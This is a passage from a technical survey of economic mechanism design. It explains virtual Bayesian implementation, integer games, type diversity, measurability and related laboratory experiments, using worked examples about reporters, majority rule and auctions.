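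The third step excludes equilibria in which, in some possible state, exactly one message isn't plain. In such a state the designer draws evenly from the list. Any other reporter could start and win the integer game by naming a high enough number, and then shift the draw towards an outcome it prefers. The argument needs only one such reporter, so it works even when there are only two reporters.

That leaves equilibria in which every message is plain but the types may be false. If the false types follow a deception that changes the outcome of f, some reporter has a pair x and y for that deception. Inequality (3) implies that one of this reporter's types gains by switching its choice from x to y. A switch by one reporter doesn't start the integer game or change the rest of the outcome, so nothing offsets the gain and the deception can't be an equilibrium.

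Every equilibrium therefore involves either honest reports or a deception that leaves f unchanged. Serrano and Vohra conclude that the outcome is always fᵋ, the mixture that the honest equilibrium produces. Strictly, a deception that leaves f unchanged might still alter one of the rules x, so the last step establishes only that every equilibrium outcome is within ε of f, which is what the designer cares about. This problem doesn't arise in the example with three clues, because every deception there changes the outcome of majority rule.

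### Why the winner is never satisfied

The canonical mechanism's integer game can have an equilibrium if the losers like the winner's choice. Serrano and Vohra's version has no equilibrium, even when all the reporters agree, because the winner always wants to have named a higher number. Suppose all three reporters in the example start the game, ask for b and name the number 5. The winner gets b with probability 5/6 plus half of the remaining 1/6, or about 0.917. If he had named 99, he would have gotten b with probability 0.995. He believes b is more likely to be right, so he would rather have named 99, and 1,000 would be better still.

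This is possible only because the designer accepts an approximation. To keep the draw from affecting the outcome, she would have to give it zero probability, and the winner would then have nothing to gain.

The change also weakens one complaint about the canonical mechanism, that two reporters who trusted each other could start the integer game and take all the goods. Starting the game now gives them control of less than ε/2 of the probability. They may still gain by acting together in other ways, such as coordinating their false types, and the theorem does not rule this out.

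### The mechanism applied to majority rule

For majority rule the mechanism is fairly short, because the same pair of rules works for all the deceptions. Each reporter names a type, chooses between the faulty majority rule and "always b", and adds an option and a number. With ε = 0.1, the designer follows the majority of the named types with probability 0.9. With probability 0.05 she applies the rule chosen by a randomly selected reporter, and with probability 0.05 she tosses a coin between a and b, unless the integer game changes the odds.

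If all three are honest and send plain messages, the chance of a right decision is

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.973.

The designer is wrong 2.7% of the time, although the reporters together always know the right answer. With ε = 0.01, her error rate is 0.27%. In the false equilibrium of ordinary majority rule, it is 10.4%.

In the new mechanism, that false equilibrium no longer exists. A reporter of type tb who expects everyone to say tb chooses "always b", since this gives it 0.96 instead of 0.9232 whenever the designer uses its choice. Its expected gain is small because the designer rarely uses that choice. But once it chooses "always b", the other reporters want to name high numbers and shift the coin toss towards b. The messages are in equilibrium only when they are all honest and plain. The theorem doesn't show how reporters would get from the false reports to the honest ones.

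This is consistent with Palfrey and Srivastava's impossibility result, which applies only to mechanisms with an equilibrium that gives *exactly* the majority outcome. When everyone behaves like type tb, b is certain under those mechanisms, but under the approximate mechanism a still has a small probability, which a deviator can reduce.

### Reporters who randomise

The theorem covers only pure strategies, so the mechanism might still have false equilibria in which reporters randomise. In the example with the 4% fault, x gives type tb 0.96 only if the majority is never wrong. If random lies sometimes produce a wrong majority, some reporter of type tb gets less than 0.96 from x and does better with "always b". The objection therefore also works against random false types, but this doesn't settle what happens if reporters also randomise over their numbers.

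Duggan's earlier sufficient condition allowed for randomising reporters and infinitely many types. In their 2009 paper, Serrano and Vohra extended their own characterisation. They require an objection to random deceptions as well as fixed ones, and assume that at least two reporters would always prefer some other rule. Majority rule in the example violates this assumption because it gives all three reporters the most they can get.

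Another limitation is that the mechanism still contains an integer game with infinitely many numbers and no best reply. Serrano and Vohra say that a modulo game could replace it and make the set of messages compact, but they don't know whether a *finite* modulo game would work. Under complete information, economists have managed without such games. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) shows that a designer can approximate any rule without them, given three or more reporters and very weak assumptions about preferences. The result assumes only that reporters discard dominated strategies in successive rounds. *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Jain and Lombardi, 2023) constructs finite mechanisms for more than three reporters that also exclude false equilibria in which reporters randomise, under a restriction on preferences called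 quasi-transferability.

With private information, a designer who rules out integer games but wants protection against randomising reporters needs more than virtual monotonicity. Serrano and Vohra note that the rule must also satisfy Abreu and Matsushima's measurability condition, which limits the types it may treat differently. In the example with two options, only constant rules satisfy that condition, so the approximation to majority rule depends on the integer game. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of work, still lists implementation by finite, direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the main unsolved problems.

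## How often virtual monotonicity holds, and what the approximation costs

Virtual monotonicity requires an objection to every deception that changes the outcome, so checking it directly takes as much work as checking Bayesian monotonicity. Serrano and Vohra (2000) proposed a simpler test called type diversity, which depends only on how each reporter's types value fixed outcomes. If the reporters pass it, every rule satisfies virtual monotonicity, and the designer has to check only incentive compatibility.

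### Type diversity

Suppose there are K options. For each type t of a reporter, let U(t) be the list of K interim utilities that the type would get if the designer always picked the first option, always picked the second, and so on. Type diversity fails if some reporter has two different types, t and t′, such that

U(t) = β · U(t′) + γ, with β > 0 and the same γ added to every entry.

The condition fails if multiplying one type's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant gives another type's utilities, because the two types would then choose alike from any set of fixed lotteries. Otherwise it holds. When there are at least three options, types can satisfy the condition and still agree on which option is best, as long as they differ in how strongly they prefer some options to others.

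The designer can use these differences to build a menu with one lottery for each type, such that every type strictly prefers its own. Serrano and Vohra prove that such a menu exists by looking at where the types' indifference curves cross. One can also write a menu down directly. Subtract the average of U(t) from each of its entries, and divide the result by its length. This gives a list v(t) whose entries sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. Let the lottery for type t pick option k with probability

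1/K + r · vₖ(t),

where r is small enough to keep every probability positive. A type t that takes the lottery meant for t′ then gets a constant plus a positive multiple of

Σ vₖ(t) · vₖ(t′) = 1 − ½ Σ [vₖ(t) − vₖ(t′)]², summed over the options.

This is highest when t′ = t, and under type diversity no other type gives an equally high value. The quadratic score worked the same way, with beliefs in place of preferences.

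In any deception, some type t of some reporter i pretends to be another type, t′. Let x be the rule that applies the lottery for whatever type reporter i names, and let y be the rule that always applies the lottery for t. The rule x is incentive compatible because only reporter i's report matters and each type of reporter i likes its own lottery best. Under the deception, x gives type t the lottery meant for t′, so type t prefers y. When everyone is honest, x gives each type of reporter i its favourite lottery from the menu, so none prefers y. These are the two inequalities of virtual monotonicity.

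The other reporters' lies don't affect this argument because neither x nor y depends on what they say, so an objector doesn't need to work out what the others are hiding.

### Two options and three

With three options, the possible lists v(t) form a circle, and with four they form a sphere. Two types violate type diversity only if they fall on the same point. That has probability zero if their utilities come from a continuous distribution, and a tiny change in one type's utilities would separate them. In this sense, almost all environments with at least three options satisfy the condition.

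With only two options, such as approve and reject, each type of reporter can prefer either the first or the second. A reporter with more than two types therefore violates type diversity, and a reporter with two types satisfies it only if the two types prefer different options.

The designer in the three-clue example is in the same position. The two fixed options are worth (0.36, 0.64) to type ta and (0.04, 0.96) to type tb, and ta's list is tb's multiplied by about 0.304, plus 0.348. Serrano and Vohra add a third option, c, which is worth 0 to everyone in every state. The lists become (0.36, 0.64, 0) and (0.04, 0.96, 0). The added constant γ must now be 0 because c is worth 0 to both types, and no single multiplier β can turn 0.04 into 0.36 and 0.96 into 0.64, so type diversity holds.

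Nobody wants c, but it lets the designer offer exchanges that the two types judge differently. For example:

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Worth to ta | Worth to tb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for ta | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.478 | 0.542 |
| Meant for tb | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.456 | 0.584 |

For majority rule, the designer can use this menu instead of an integer game. Each reporter names a type. With probability 1 − ε the designer follows the majority, and with probability ε she picks a reporter at random and applies the lottery for the type it named. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In each of the 63 deceptions, some lying type could tell the truth without losing anything under majority rule, and would strictly gain from the menu. For instance, when everyone says tb, a reporter of type ta can't change the majority, but if it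 names its true type, it gets the lottery it prefers when it is picked.

The third option doesn't help with exact implementation of majority rule. If everyone says tb, the outcome is still b for certain, and both types like b best.

### Types with the same tastes

Under private values, a reporter's beliefs about the others don't affect how much it values a fixed lottery. Two types with the same tastes but different beliefs therefore violate type diversity, no matter how many options there are.

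Yan's board has this problem because both analysts care only about their pay, whatever signals they have seen. If the chief executive has no signal of her own, no mechanism can rule out the equilibrium in which both analysts always lie, so a fully implementable rule must give the same outcome after two high signals as after two low ones. The board wants to invest in one case and leave the market in the other, so every fully implementable rule is at least 1/2 away from the one it wants.

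The best-known failure is an example in Serrano and Vohra (2001), *Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, where only constant rules are virtually implementable, although many others are incentive compatible. Stricter equilibrium concepts don't help much, since only constant rules meet the necessary conditions for implementation in undominated or perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, attribute the failure to all types having the same interim preferences and compare the example to basic insurance problems, where the only uncertainty concerns information.

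Virtual monotonicity can hold even when types share interim preferences. In the original three-clue example, both types rank all fixed lotteries alike, but the condition holds because the faulty majority rule depends on what the others report.

Artemov and colleagues call such failures "rare", which is true if all combinations of utilities are equally plausible. But a designer may well consult people whose tastes don't depend on what they know, such as analysts who want to be paid, and then she has to deal with one of these failures.

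### Incentive consistency

Duggan described his condition, incentive consistency, as weak because every rule satisfies it under standard assumptions. Roughly, it requires an auxiliary incentive compatible rule whose direct mechanism has no equilibrium in which reporters tell lies that would change the outcome of f. Type diversity guarantees that such a rule exists, because the designer can pick a reporter at random and apply the menu lottery for the type that reporter names, which makes honesty the only equilibrium.

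In a direct mechanism, a reporter can respond to a lie only by naming another type. With two options and three clues, every auxiliary rule has some combination of three named types that makes b as likely as possible. If the reporters always name that combination, none of them can make b more likely by changing their own report. Since both types prefer b, this is an equilibrium, and only constant rules are safe from it. Virtual monotonicity can hold where incentive consistency fails because it allows a separate message for objecting.

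Once c is available, every rule is incentive consistent too, although Duggan's assumption about favourite outcomes still excludes the example.

### The price of being nearly right

In the original example with ε = 0.01, Serrano and Vohra's mechanism has an error rate of 0.27% when the reporters are honest, mostly because of the coin toss. If it works as intended, it produces fewer errors on average than ordinary majority rule whenever reporters under majority rule have more than a 2.6% chance of falling into the false equilibrium, where the error rate is 10.4%.

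The average may not reassure a designer if one of the errors would be a disaster. She would sometimes have to toss a coin even after learning the answer from three honest reports. If she has options besides a and b, she can reduce the danger. The random draw only needs a list of outcomes among which no type is ever wholly indifferent, so she can leave a disastrous outcome off the list if milder ones will do. She can also build a menu from any harmless options that the types value differently.

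The reporters must also believe that she will carry this out, although they will rarely have seen her do so. With ε = 0.01, she uses any given reporter's choice of rule in only one decision in 600.

A closer approximation doesn't have to make the mechanism more complicated. The messages in Serrano and Vohra's mechanism are the same for every ε. Under certain separability conditions, the mechanisms in Arya, Glover and Young's *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (1995) also keep the set of messages small however close the approximation. But the reward for objecting shrinks as ε falls.

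### How much an objector gains

Suppose everyone says tb. A reporter of type tb that chooses "always b" over the faulty majority rule gains 0.96 − 0.9232 = 0.0368 if the designer uses its choice. If one pair of rules serves for all the deceptions and ε = 0.01, the designer does so with probability 0.01/6, so the expected gain is about 0.00006. If the designer lists 63 pairs separately and the reporter gains from switching in only one of them, the expected gain is about 0.000001. For a reporter to whom the right decision is worth $10,000, these gains are 61 cents and 1 cent.

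A larger ε would raise the objector's gain, but the error rate would rise in proportion. At ε = 0.385 the mechanism would make as many errors with honest reporters as ordinary majority rule makes in its false equilibrium, and the objector would still gain only 0.0024. The designer could do somewhat better by tossing fewer coins and using the reporters' choices more often. She can't increase the fault in x beyond 4%, because reporters of type tb would then object to honest reports as well.

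This problem arises with any false equilibrium of the direct mechanism for f. If the reporters send the same false types in Serrano and Vohra's mechanism, with no objections and no numbers, nobody can gain by changing the part of the decision that follows f, and everything else has total probability ε. So no reporter can gain more than ε times the difference between its best and worst outcomes. If reporters overlook gains of that size, every false equilibrium of the direct mechanism survives.

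A rule from Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, shows how strongly incentives can favor everyone giving the same report over honesty. The rule applies to the three-option version of the example, with the probability of type tb changed to 0.99. The designer picks b if all three reporters say ta. Otherwise she follows the majority with probability 0.9 and picks the other of a and b with probability 0.1. The rule is incentive compatible, and honest reporters get about 0.9. But if everyone always says ta, she always picks b, which gives type ta 0.98 and type tb 0.9999. A reporter who says tb instead gets between 0.10 and 0.12.

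Type diversity holds here, so the rule is virtually implementable. In Serrano and Vohra's mechanism, however, a reporter can object and name a high number while still claiming to be ta. The lie stops being an equilibrium because the reporters keep wanting to name higher numbers. While they do this, the designer still picks b at least 99% of the time if ε = 0.01. The reporters benefit so much from the lie that it is hard to see why they would abandon it.

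"Almost all environments" includes many in which two types have nearly identical preferences. With the menu constructed above, the gain from honesty is proportional to the squared distance between v(t) and v(t′), so types that are ten times closer have a hundredth of the incentive. A menu designed for only two types can give a stronger incentive, but that incentive also shrinks to zero as their preferences converge.

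### Costs, slips and ties

If reporters would give up more than 0.00006 to avoid the effort of objecting, nobody objects and everyone can go on saying tb. A slight wish to agree with colleagues would have the same effect. Small motives can also help the designer. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) shows that an arbitrarily small preference for honesty can greatly simplify full implementation when reporters have complete or non-exclusive information.

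Ties are another weakness. With a 4% fault in x, an honest reporter of type tb whose colleagues are also honest gets 0.96 whether it objects or not. If it thinks the others occasionally misreport their types by mistake, x is worth slightly less than 0.96 to it, so it objects. The designer can prevent this by reducing the fault to 2%. Type tb then loses 0.02 by objecting to honest reports, and the honest equilibrium survives even if others misreport about 5% of the time. But the gain from objecting when everyone says tb falls to 0.0184, so a reporter that is unsure whether its colleagues are all honest or all saying tb will object only if it thinks there is at least a 52% chance that they are all saying tb.

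Mistakes in the rest of the message do more damage. Suppose each reporter has a small chance of accidentally objecting or naming a number. Naming a high number then has no effect if nobody else slips, and wins control of the random draw if someone does. Every reporter therefore wants to name a high number, and no number is high enough, so honest, plain messages are no longer an equilibrium. The designer still follows f with probability 1 − ε, so the damage to the decision is limited if the reporters keep naming their true types, but they may equally name false ones. The theorem ruled out false reports because they led to a contest without a best reply, and honest reports now lead to the same contest.

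### Raising the stakes

If the designer can pay the reporters, she could reward an objection with money as well as through the decision, by attaching large payments to the rare cases in which she uses a reporter's choice. In the example, raising the reward from 61 cents to $100 would require multiplying the stakes by about 163. Because the choice counts only once in 600 decisions, the payments for a right and a wrong choice would have to differ by $60,000 on average. As with Crémer and McLean's lotteries, this may fail if reporters dislike risk or can't afford to lose.

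She could instead attach a smaller payment to the choice in every decision. The reward for objecting then no longer shrinks with ε, so she can make the decision itself as accurate as she likes. Serrano and Vohra credit Matsushima with showing in 1993 that side payments can make Bayesian monotonicity unnecessary.

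## Reporters who only discard bad strategies, and designers who do not know beliefs

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each reporter correctly predicts what every type of every other reporter will do. The designer also has to know what each type believes. Economists have tried to drop each of these assumptions.

### Sorting types into cells

A weaker assumption is that reporters avoid strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that they know this about each other. We can then delete the dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on until there are none left to delete. If every surviving combination gives the right outcome, the designer doesn't need the reporters to predict each other's strategies. Every equilibrium, including those in which reporters randomise, also gives the right outcome, because this procedure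 never deletes an equilibrium strategy.

To approximate a rule in this way, the designer needs it to be incentive compatible and to satisfy Abreu and Matsushima's measurability condition. Artemov and colleagues describe measurability as an algorithm for sorting each reporter's types into cells:

1. Put all of a reporter's types in one cell.
2. Separate any two types that have different preferences over fixed lotteries.
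3. Consider lotteries that depend on which cells the *other* reporters' types are in, and separate any two types that have different preferences over these.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new, smaller cells until nothing splits.

A rule is measurable if it treats all the types in a final cell alike.

Take the manufacturer who wants his machine approved whether or not it is safe, and suppose the inspector wants approval only if her test went well. Step 2 separates her two types but not his. He thinks a good test has a 70% chance if the machine is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. Suppose he can choose between approval only if her test went well and a 55% chance of approval regardless of the test. He prefers the first if his machine is safe (70% against 55%) and the second if it is unsafe (55% against 40%). Step 3 therefore separates his types too, and every rule is measurable.

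If the inspector also wanted approval in every case, step 2 would not separate any reporter's types. There would be no cells for a lottery to depend on, so the algorithm would stop and only constant rules would be measurable. Differences in belief can separate one reporter's types only after differences in taste have separated another's. This is also why majority rule fails the condition in the example with three clues and two options.

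To see why the condition is necessary, suppose first that each reporter sends the same message whatever their type. Types that step 2 doesn't separate have the same best replies to this, so each reporter has a best reply in which those types send the same message, and it survives the first round of deletion. Types that step 3 doesn't separate share a best reply to these new strategies, and so on. Some surviving strategies therefore have all the types in a final cell send the same message, so the outcome is the same for all of those types.

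### Many reports and a small penalty

The mechanism in Artemov and colleagues adapts one by Abreu and Matsushima, who used small fines. It needs no money and no integer game. It is simplest when step 2 already separates all the types, so that the designer has a menu of fixed lotteries from which each type strictly prefers its own. Each reporter names its type J + 1 times in one message: an opening report, and then J main reports in a fixed order. The designer then chooses as follows:

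- With probability ε, she picks a reporter at random and applies the menu lottery for the type in its opening report.
- With probability ε², she picks a reporter at random and gives it the menu lottery that its opening type likes best. But if it was among the first to contradict its opening report, it gets the lottery that this type likes least.
- Otherwise she picks one of the J main reports at random and applies f to the types everyone named there. A tiny chance of a menu lottery makes honesty strictly better than lying when the others are honest.

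A reporter who lies in the opening report loses their favourite lottery in the first part. The lie can also affect the second part, but that part has a much smaller probability, so the designer can choose ε such that lying is dominated.

Once the opening reports are honest, honesty is also best in the first main report if nobody else lies there, because f is incentive compatible. If someone else does lie there, an honest reporter avoids the penalty because the other reporter lied first. A lie could gain something through f, but the designer uses this report with a probability of only about 1/J. If J is large enough, the penalty outweighs the gain, so reporters discard lies in the first main report. The same argument then applies to each later report in turn.

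When the algorithm needs further steps, as it does for the manufacturer, the opening reports also determine lotteries that depend on other reporters' cells. The designer gives these lotteries less weight, so that the inspector has no reason to lie to influence the manufacturer's lottery. She discards her false opening reports first, and he then discards his.

The number of reports can be very large. Under majority rule with the third option c, the menu given earlier and ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces the payoff of a reporter of type ta by 0.022 with probability 0.01²/3, an average loss of about 0.0000007. When the others' lies make lying most tempting, this reporter can gain up to 0.60/J by lying in one main report, so J must be about 810,000. A better menu offers a choice between a for certain and a lottery that gives b with probability 1/4 and c otherwise. This reduces J to about 89,000,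 and accepting ε = 0.1 reduces it further, to about 800.

### What only an integer game can reach

Virtual monotonicity is strictly weaker than measurability, so Bayesian equilibrium lets a designer approximate some rules that she can't reach by deleting dominated strategies. Serrano and Vohra show what these extra rules require, using an example by Duggan. Two reporters each have type 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability, and the designer wants the following choices:

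| | Second reporter has type 1 | Second reporter has type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reporter has type 1 | a | b |
| First reporter has type 2 | d | c |

The first reporter values a at 3, and b and d at 2. He values c at 3 if the second reporter has type 2 and at 2.5 otherwise. The second reporter values b at 3, and a and c at 2. She values d at 3 if the first reporter has type 2 and at 2.5 otherwise. Neither reporter's beliefs or utility depend on their own type, so the algorithm never separates one type of a reporter from another, and only constant rules are measurable.

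Yet honesty is the direct mechanism's only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The first reporter wants the two named types to match and the second wants them to differ, so any other fixed pattern gives one of them a reason to change. But there is also a false equilibrium in which they randomise. If each reporter tells the truth a third of the time when they have type 1 and half the time when they have type 2, both expect a payoff of about 2.42 whatever they say.

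The designer can break it by letting the first reporter ask for *a* whenever the second claims type 2, and for *b* whenever she claims type 1. If she is honest, he gets 2.5 from this request, the same as under the rule. If she randomises as described, she claims type 2 more often, and he gets 2.58 from the request but 2.42 under the rule.

To add such messages without creating new false equilibria, the designer needs an irregular mechanism, such as an integer game, in which reporters sometimes have no best reply. In a finite mechanism, types in the same final cell have the same best replies to strategies that treat all types in a cell alike. An equilibrium when reporters are limited to such strategies therefore remains an equilibrium when they may use any strategy, but its outcome can't depend on differences within a cell. Serrano and Vohra conclude that every rule in the gap between the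 two conditions needs an irregular mechanism once reporters may randomise. Their positive theorem assumes an economic environment. Duggan's example isn't one, because always choosing a fully satisfies the first reporter, but the theorem applies if the designer can also hand out money.

They also argue that for a single rule, Bayesian monotonicity already guarantees an objection to random deceptions. This can fail because the deceptions in a random mix may need different objections. Suppose demand is high with probability 2/3, and only a clerk, who cares only about his pay, knows whether it is. The board wants to expand if demand is high. A manager, who prefers expansion in any case, can object if the clerk always says "high", always says "low" or always lies, because each of these plans changes how often the clerk says "high". But if the clerk says "high" at random with probability 2/3, regardless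 of demand, he says it as often as he would if he were honest. Any request that then benefits the manager would also benefit him if the clerk were honest. The rule therefore satisfies Bayesian monotonicity, but no mechanism can rule out this false equilibrium.

### When the designer doesn't know what reporters believe

Artemov and colleagues quote Robert Wilson, who in 1987 urged game theorists to stop assuming that everyone knows one player's probability assessment of another's preferences or information. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris later asked what a designer can do if she knows only which payoff types are possible. A payoff type is the part of a reporter's private information that affects someone's utility, such as a clue or a test result. It does not include the reporter's beliefs about the others. Bergemann and Morris require the designer's mechanism to work whatever the reporters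 believe about each other's payoff types, each other's beliefs, and so on.

Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *Evaluating the Conditions for Robust Mechanism Design*, compare the three conditions that result. The first is ex post incentive compatibility. For every reporter i, every state t and every false claim tᵢ′,

uᵢ(f(t), t) ≥ uᵢ(f(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′), t).

Every form of robust implementation requires that a reporter not gain by lying when the others are honest, even if it knows their types. Exact implementation also requires robust monotonicity, which is Bayesian monotonicity for all possible beliefs. Approximate implementation by deleting dominated strategies also requires robust measurability, which is measurability for all possible beliefs.

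Majority rule in the example with three clues is ex post incentive compatible, because honesty gives everyone the highest payoff in every state. But with two options it fails the other two conditions, which must hold for every belief, including the belief that each clue points to b with probability 0.8.

The first condition is already very strict for a reporter who always wants approval. Whatever the others report, the manufacturer would make the claim most likely to win approval, so his claim can't affect the decision. When the designer knew his beliefs, she could at least use his claim to decide which of the others' reports led to approval. Kunimoto and Serrano report that Jehiel and colleagues, and later Hashimoto, proved that if preferences are unrestricted and payoff types vary continuously, almost always only constant rules are ex post incentive compatible. Other economists have found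 useful exceptions, including some auctions.

### How much one reporter may matter to another

In one family of auctions, Bergemann and Morris found an exact limit. Each of n bidders has a signal θᵢ between 0 and 1, and the object is worth

θᵢ + γ · (the sum of the other bidders' signals)

to bidder i. The number γ measures how strongly one bidder's information affects another's value. Robust monotonicity and robust measurability both reduce to the same requirement, γ < 1/(n − 1), so a designer gains nothing by accepting an approximation.

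The limit comes from how the bidders reason about each other's reports. Suppose a bidder does best when the value the designer calculates for him from the reported signals equals his true value. If he expects the others to understate their signals by a total of 0.5, he overstates his own by γ × 0.5. Now suppose there are three bidders and γ = 0.4. No report can be wrong by more than 1 to begin with, so nobody wants to misreport by more than 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Knowing this, nobody wants to misreport by more than 0.64, then 0.51, and so on down to zero. If γ is 0.5 or more, the errors need not shrink, and the bidders can justify false reports by expecting false reports from each other.

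The limit on γ becomes stricter as the number of bidders grows. It is 0.5 with three bidders and 0.1 with eleven, and γ must be below it. If the object is worth the same to everyone, as in the auction of oil leases, γ is 1 and the requirement fails for any number of bidders. By contrast, when the designer knew the reporters' beliefs, extra reporters with overlapping information made honesty easier to obtain.

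### Asking reporters for their beliefs

Artemov and colleagues object that this approach demands too much. They allow the designer to ask each reporter what probabilities it assigns to the others' payoff types, since people can usually assess simple probabilities. The designer and the reporters must know a finite list of possible answers, but they needn't know what any reporter believes about the others' beliefs.

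The repeated-report mechanism then works with each reporter's payoff type and probabilities in place of its type. If these combinations satisfy type diversity, as they almost always do with at least three options, a designer can approximate any rule that is incentive compatible for the listed beliefs. Without type diversity, a designer can approximate a rule if and only if it is measurable and incentive compatible for the listed beliefs.

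The two approaches differ mainly in how many beliefs the designer allows. Kunimoto and Serrano show that if she allows nearly all of them, incentive compatibility becomes ex post incentive compatibility again, because a reporter who would gain by lying in even one state would lie if he were almost certain of that state. Allowing only a short list of beliefs avoids this, but the designer then has to be confident that the list contains the reporters' actual beliefs.

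Kunimoto and Serrano also claim that, under a mild condition on preferences, type diversity holds for almost all beliefs even without a finite list. This can't be true in general. With three options, a type's possible preferences form a circle, and its preferences trace an arc as its beliefs change. If the arcs of two payoff types overlap, many pairs of ordinary beliefs give the two types the same preferences. Such a match is unlikely with a finite list of beliefs but unavoidable when all beliefs are allowed.

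A designer who wants a mechanism to work for all beliefs about beliefs does not have to treat randomisation separately. Artemov and colleagues point out that one can replace a reporter who randomises with a larger set of types that each send a fixed message. A mechanism that works for every such set therefore also has no false equilibria with randomisation.

### Exact implementation without equilibrium

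A related approach assumes only that reporters send messages that are best replies to something the others might reasonably do. Economists call the messages that survive this reasoning rationalizable. Jain and Lombardi (2022), in *On Interim Rationalizable Monotonicity*, show that the condition in their title is necessary and sufficient for a designer to implement a rule exactly under this assumption, using a mechanism that also has an equilibrium without randomisation. Bergemann and Morris, and Oury and Tercieux, had introduced the condition, but their sufficiency results assumed that the designer could find a punishment for every reporter, whatever that reporter believed.

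Jain and Lombardi give an example that violates this assumption. Two reporters each have two types, and the designer uses the direct mechanism. The second reporter does best by being honest whatever the first says. When she has one of her types, the first reporter is indifferent between all four options, so the designer can't punish him. When she has the other type, he does best by being honest if she is. His lies are therefore eliminated once hers have been. Jain and Lombardi restate their condition as a step-by-step deletion of deceptions that resembles the measurability algorithm.

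Their result also affects designers who would be content with a single good equilibrium. If such a designer wants that equilibrium to be strict and to keep giving the right outcome when her model of the reporters' beliefs is slightly wrong, her rule must be fully implementable in rationalizable messages. Majority rule with two options isn't, so she can't make its honest equilibrium robust in this sense.

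### Laboratory tests

The proof for the repeated-report mechanism may take thousands of rounds of deletion. Glazer and Rosenthal doubted in 1992 that people would follow such a chain of reasoning, while Abreu and Matsushima expected their mechanism to do reasonably well. Sefton and Yavaş tested the mechanism in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (1996), using a game that Glazer and Rosenthal had proposed.

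Two players each choose red or blue. Both get 480 points if they both choose red, 240 if they both choose blue, and nothing otherwise. The designer wants blue. She splits the game into T pieces with 1/T of the points in each, has both players submit all their choices at once, and imposes a 90-point fine on whoever chooses red first, or on both if they tie. With six or more pieces, 480/T is less than 90, so choosing red in the first piece is dominated. Red in the second piece is then dominated as well, and so on to the last, so the theory predicts only blue.

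Ninety students took part in three sessions, one each with 4, 8 and 12 pieces. Each student played 14 paid rounds, each against a different opponent. In the last seven rounds with 8 or 12 pieces, only about one decision in thirty was entirely blue. Players typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red. With 4 pieces the theory doesn't single out blue, but 29 of the 30 players chose only blue in the last round. Adding pieces should have strengthened the mechanism, but it lowered the share of blue choices.

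This was a hard test because the designer wanted an outcome that both players liked less. In a second experiment, Sefton and Yavaş chose a target that was better for both players but riskier. The mechanism did better and extra pieces helped, but the theory still predicted behaviour poorly.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the mechanism with a sequential version by Glazer and Perry. In that version the players take turns, and the *last* to choose the unwanted option pays the fine, so they can reason backwards from the end. Both versions had ten pieces and a fine of 50, and agreement on the unwanted option paid 200 in total, against 100 for the wanted one. The games reached the predicted outcome this often:

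| | First paid round | Last round | All paid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous version | 0% (0 of 43 games) | 30% | 15% |
| Sequential version | 7% (3 of 44 games) | 18% | 10% |

Players rarely made the mistakes that one step of reasoning rules out. In the simultaneous version, 95% of their strategies were undominated. They made mistakes in the later steps of reasoning but improved with practice. At first they chose the wanted option about three or four times before switching, and by the last round they chose it most of the time.

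All the players in these experiments knew the payoffs, so the results don't show how people with private information would behave. But ten pieces were too many for most players, and even the better menu for majority rule requires 89,000 reports at ε = 0.01.

### Reporters who learn by trial and error

The improvement with practice suggests designing for reporters who learn instead of reasoning ahead. One simple way to learn is regret matching. After each round, a player calculates how much more it would have earned so far if it had sent a different message every time it sent its current one. It then switches to that other message with a probability proportional to this regret. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if all players do this, their long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. These are patterns of play, possibly coordinated by shared signals, in which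 no player gains by always replacing one message with another.

Every Bayesian or Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who implements in correlated equilibrium has more false equilibria to eliminate. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, prove that when reporters know the state and the designer can use lotteries and payments, she can still implement every rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity, the same condition that Nash implementation requires. Their mechanism is finite and works with two or more reporters.

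Each reporter names the whole state twice. The designer picks two reporters at random, possibly the same one twice. She takes the claimed state from one reporter's second report, and the other's own type from the other's first report. If someone of that type would prefer some alternative that they wouldn't want if the claimed state were true, she treats this as a challenge. She then carries out the alternative, with a small chance of running a menu lottery instead, which rewards reporters for giving their own type honestly. If there is no challenge, she applies the rule to the claimed state.

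Maskin monotonicity ensures that someone challenges every false claim that changes the outcome. If another reporter challenges a claim, the reporter who made it pays a fine larger than anything a lie could gain. Further payments deal with the case in which the only person who would challenge a claim is the one who made it. In equilibrium nobody makes a challenge or pays.

Banerjee and colleagues also simulate a buyer and a seller who use regret matching without knowing each other's preferences, and report that the two converge to the right outcome. The poker program Pluribus, which beat top professionals, uses a variant of the same learning method, so the assumption may suit software at least as well as people.

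The guarantee is about long-run averages when the reporters play the game many times with the same state. While they are learning, the designer may often implement the wrong outcome, and the reporters may pay the fines. The theorem also doesn't cover reporters with private information. The designer would then have to rule out false correlated equilibria even though no one else knows what each reporter has seen.

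## Payments that remove false equilibria

In Whitmeyer's game with two reporters, adding a message, C, removes the equilibrium in which both lie. Suppose honesty is worth 1 to the designer and joint lying 0, and she values a mechanism at the average of its worst and best equilibria. The direct mechanism is worth 0.5 to her, and the one with the extra message is worth 1. Whitmeyer's conclusion that only an optimistic designer can always rely on truthful direct mechanisms holds even when environments are restricted to those with private values and independent types.

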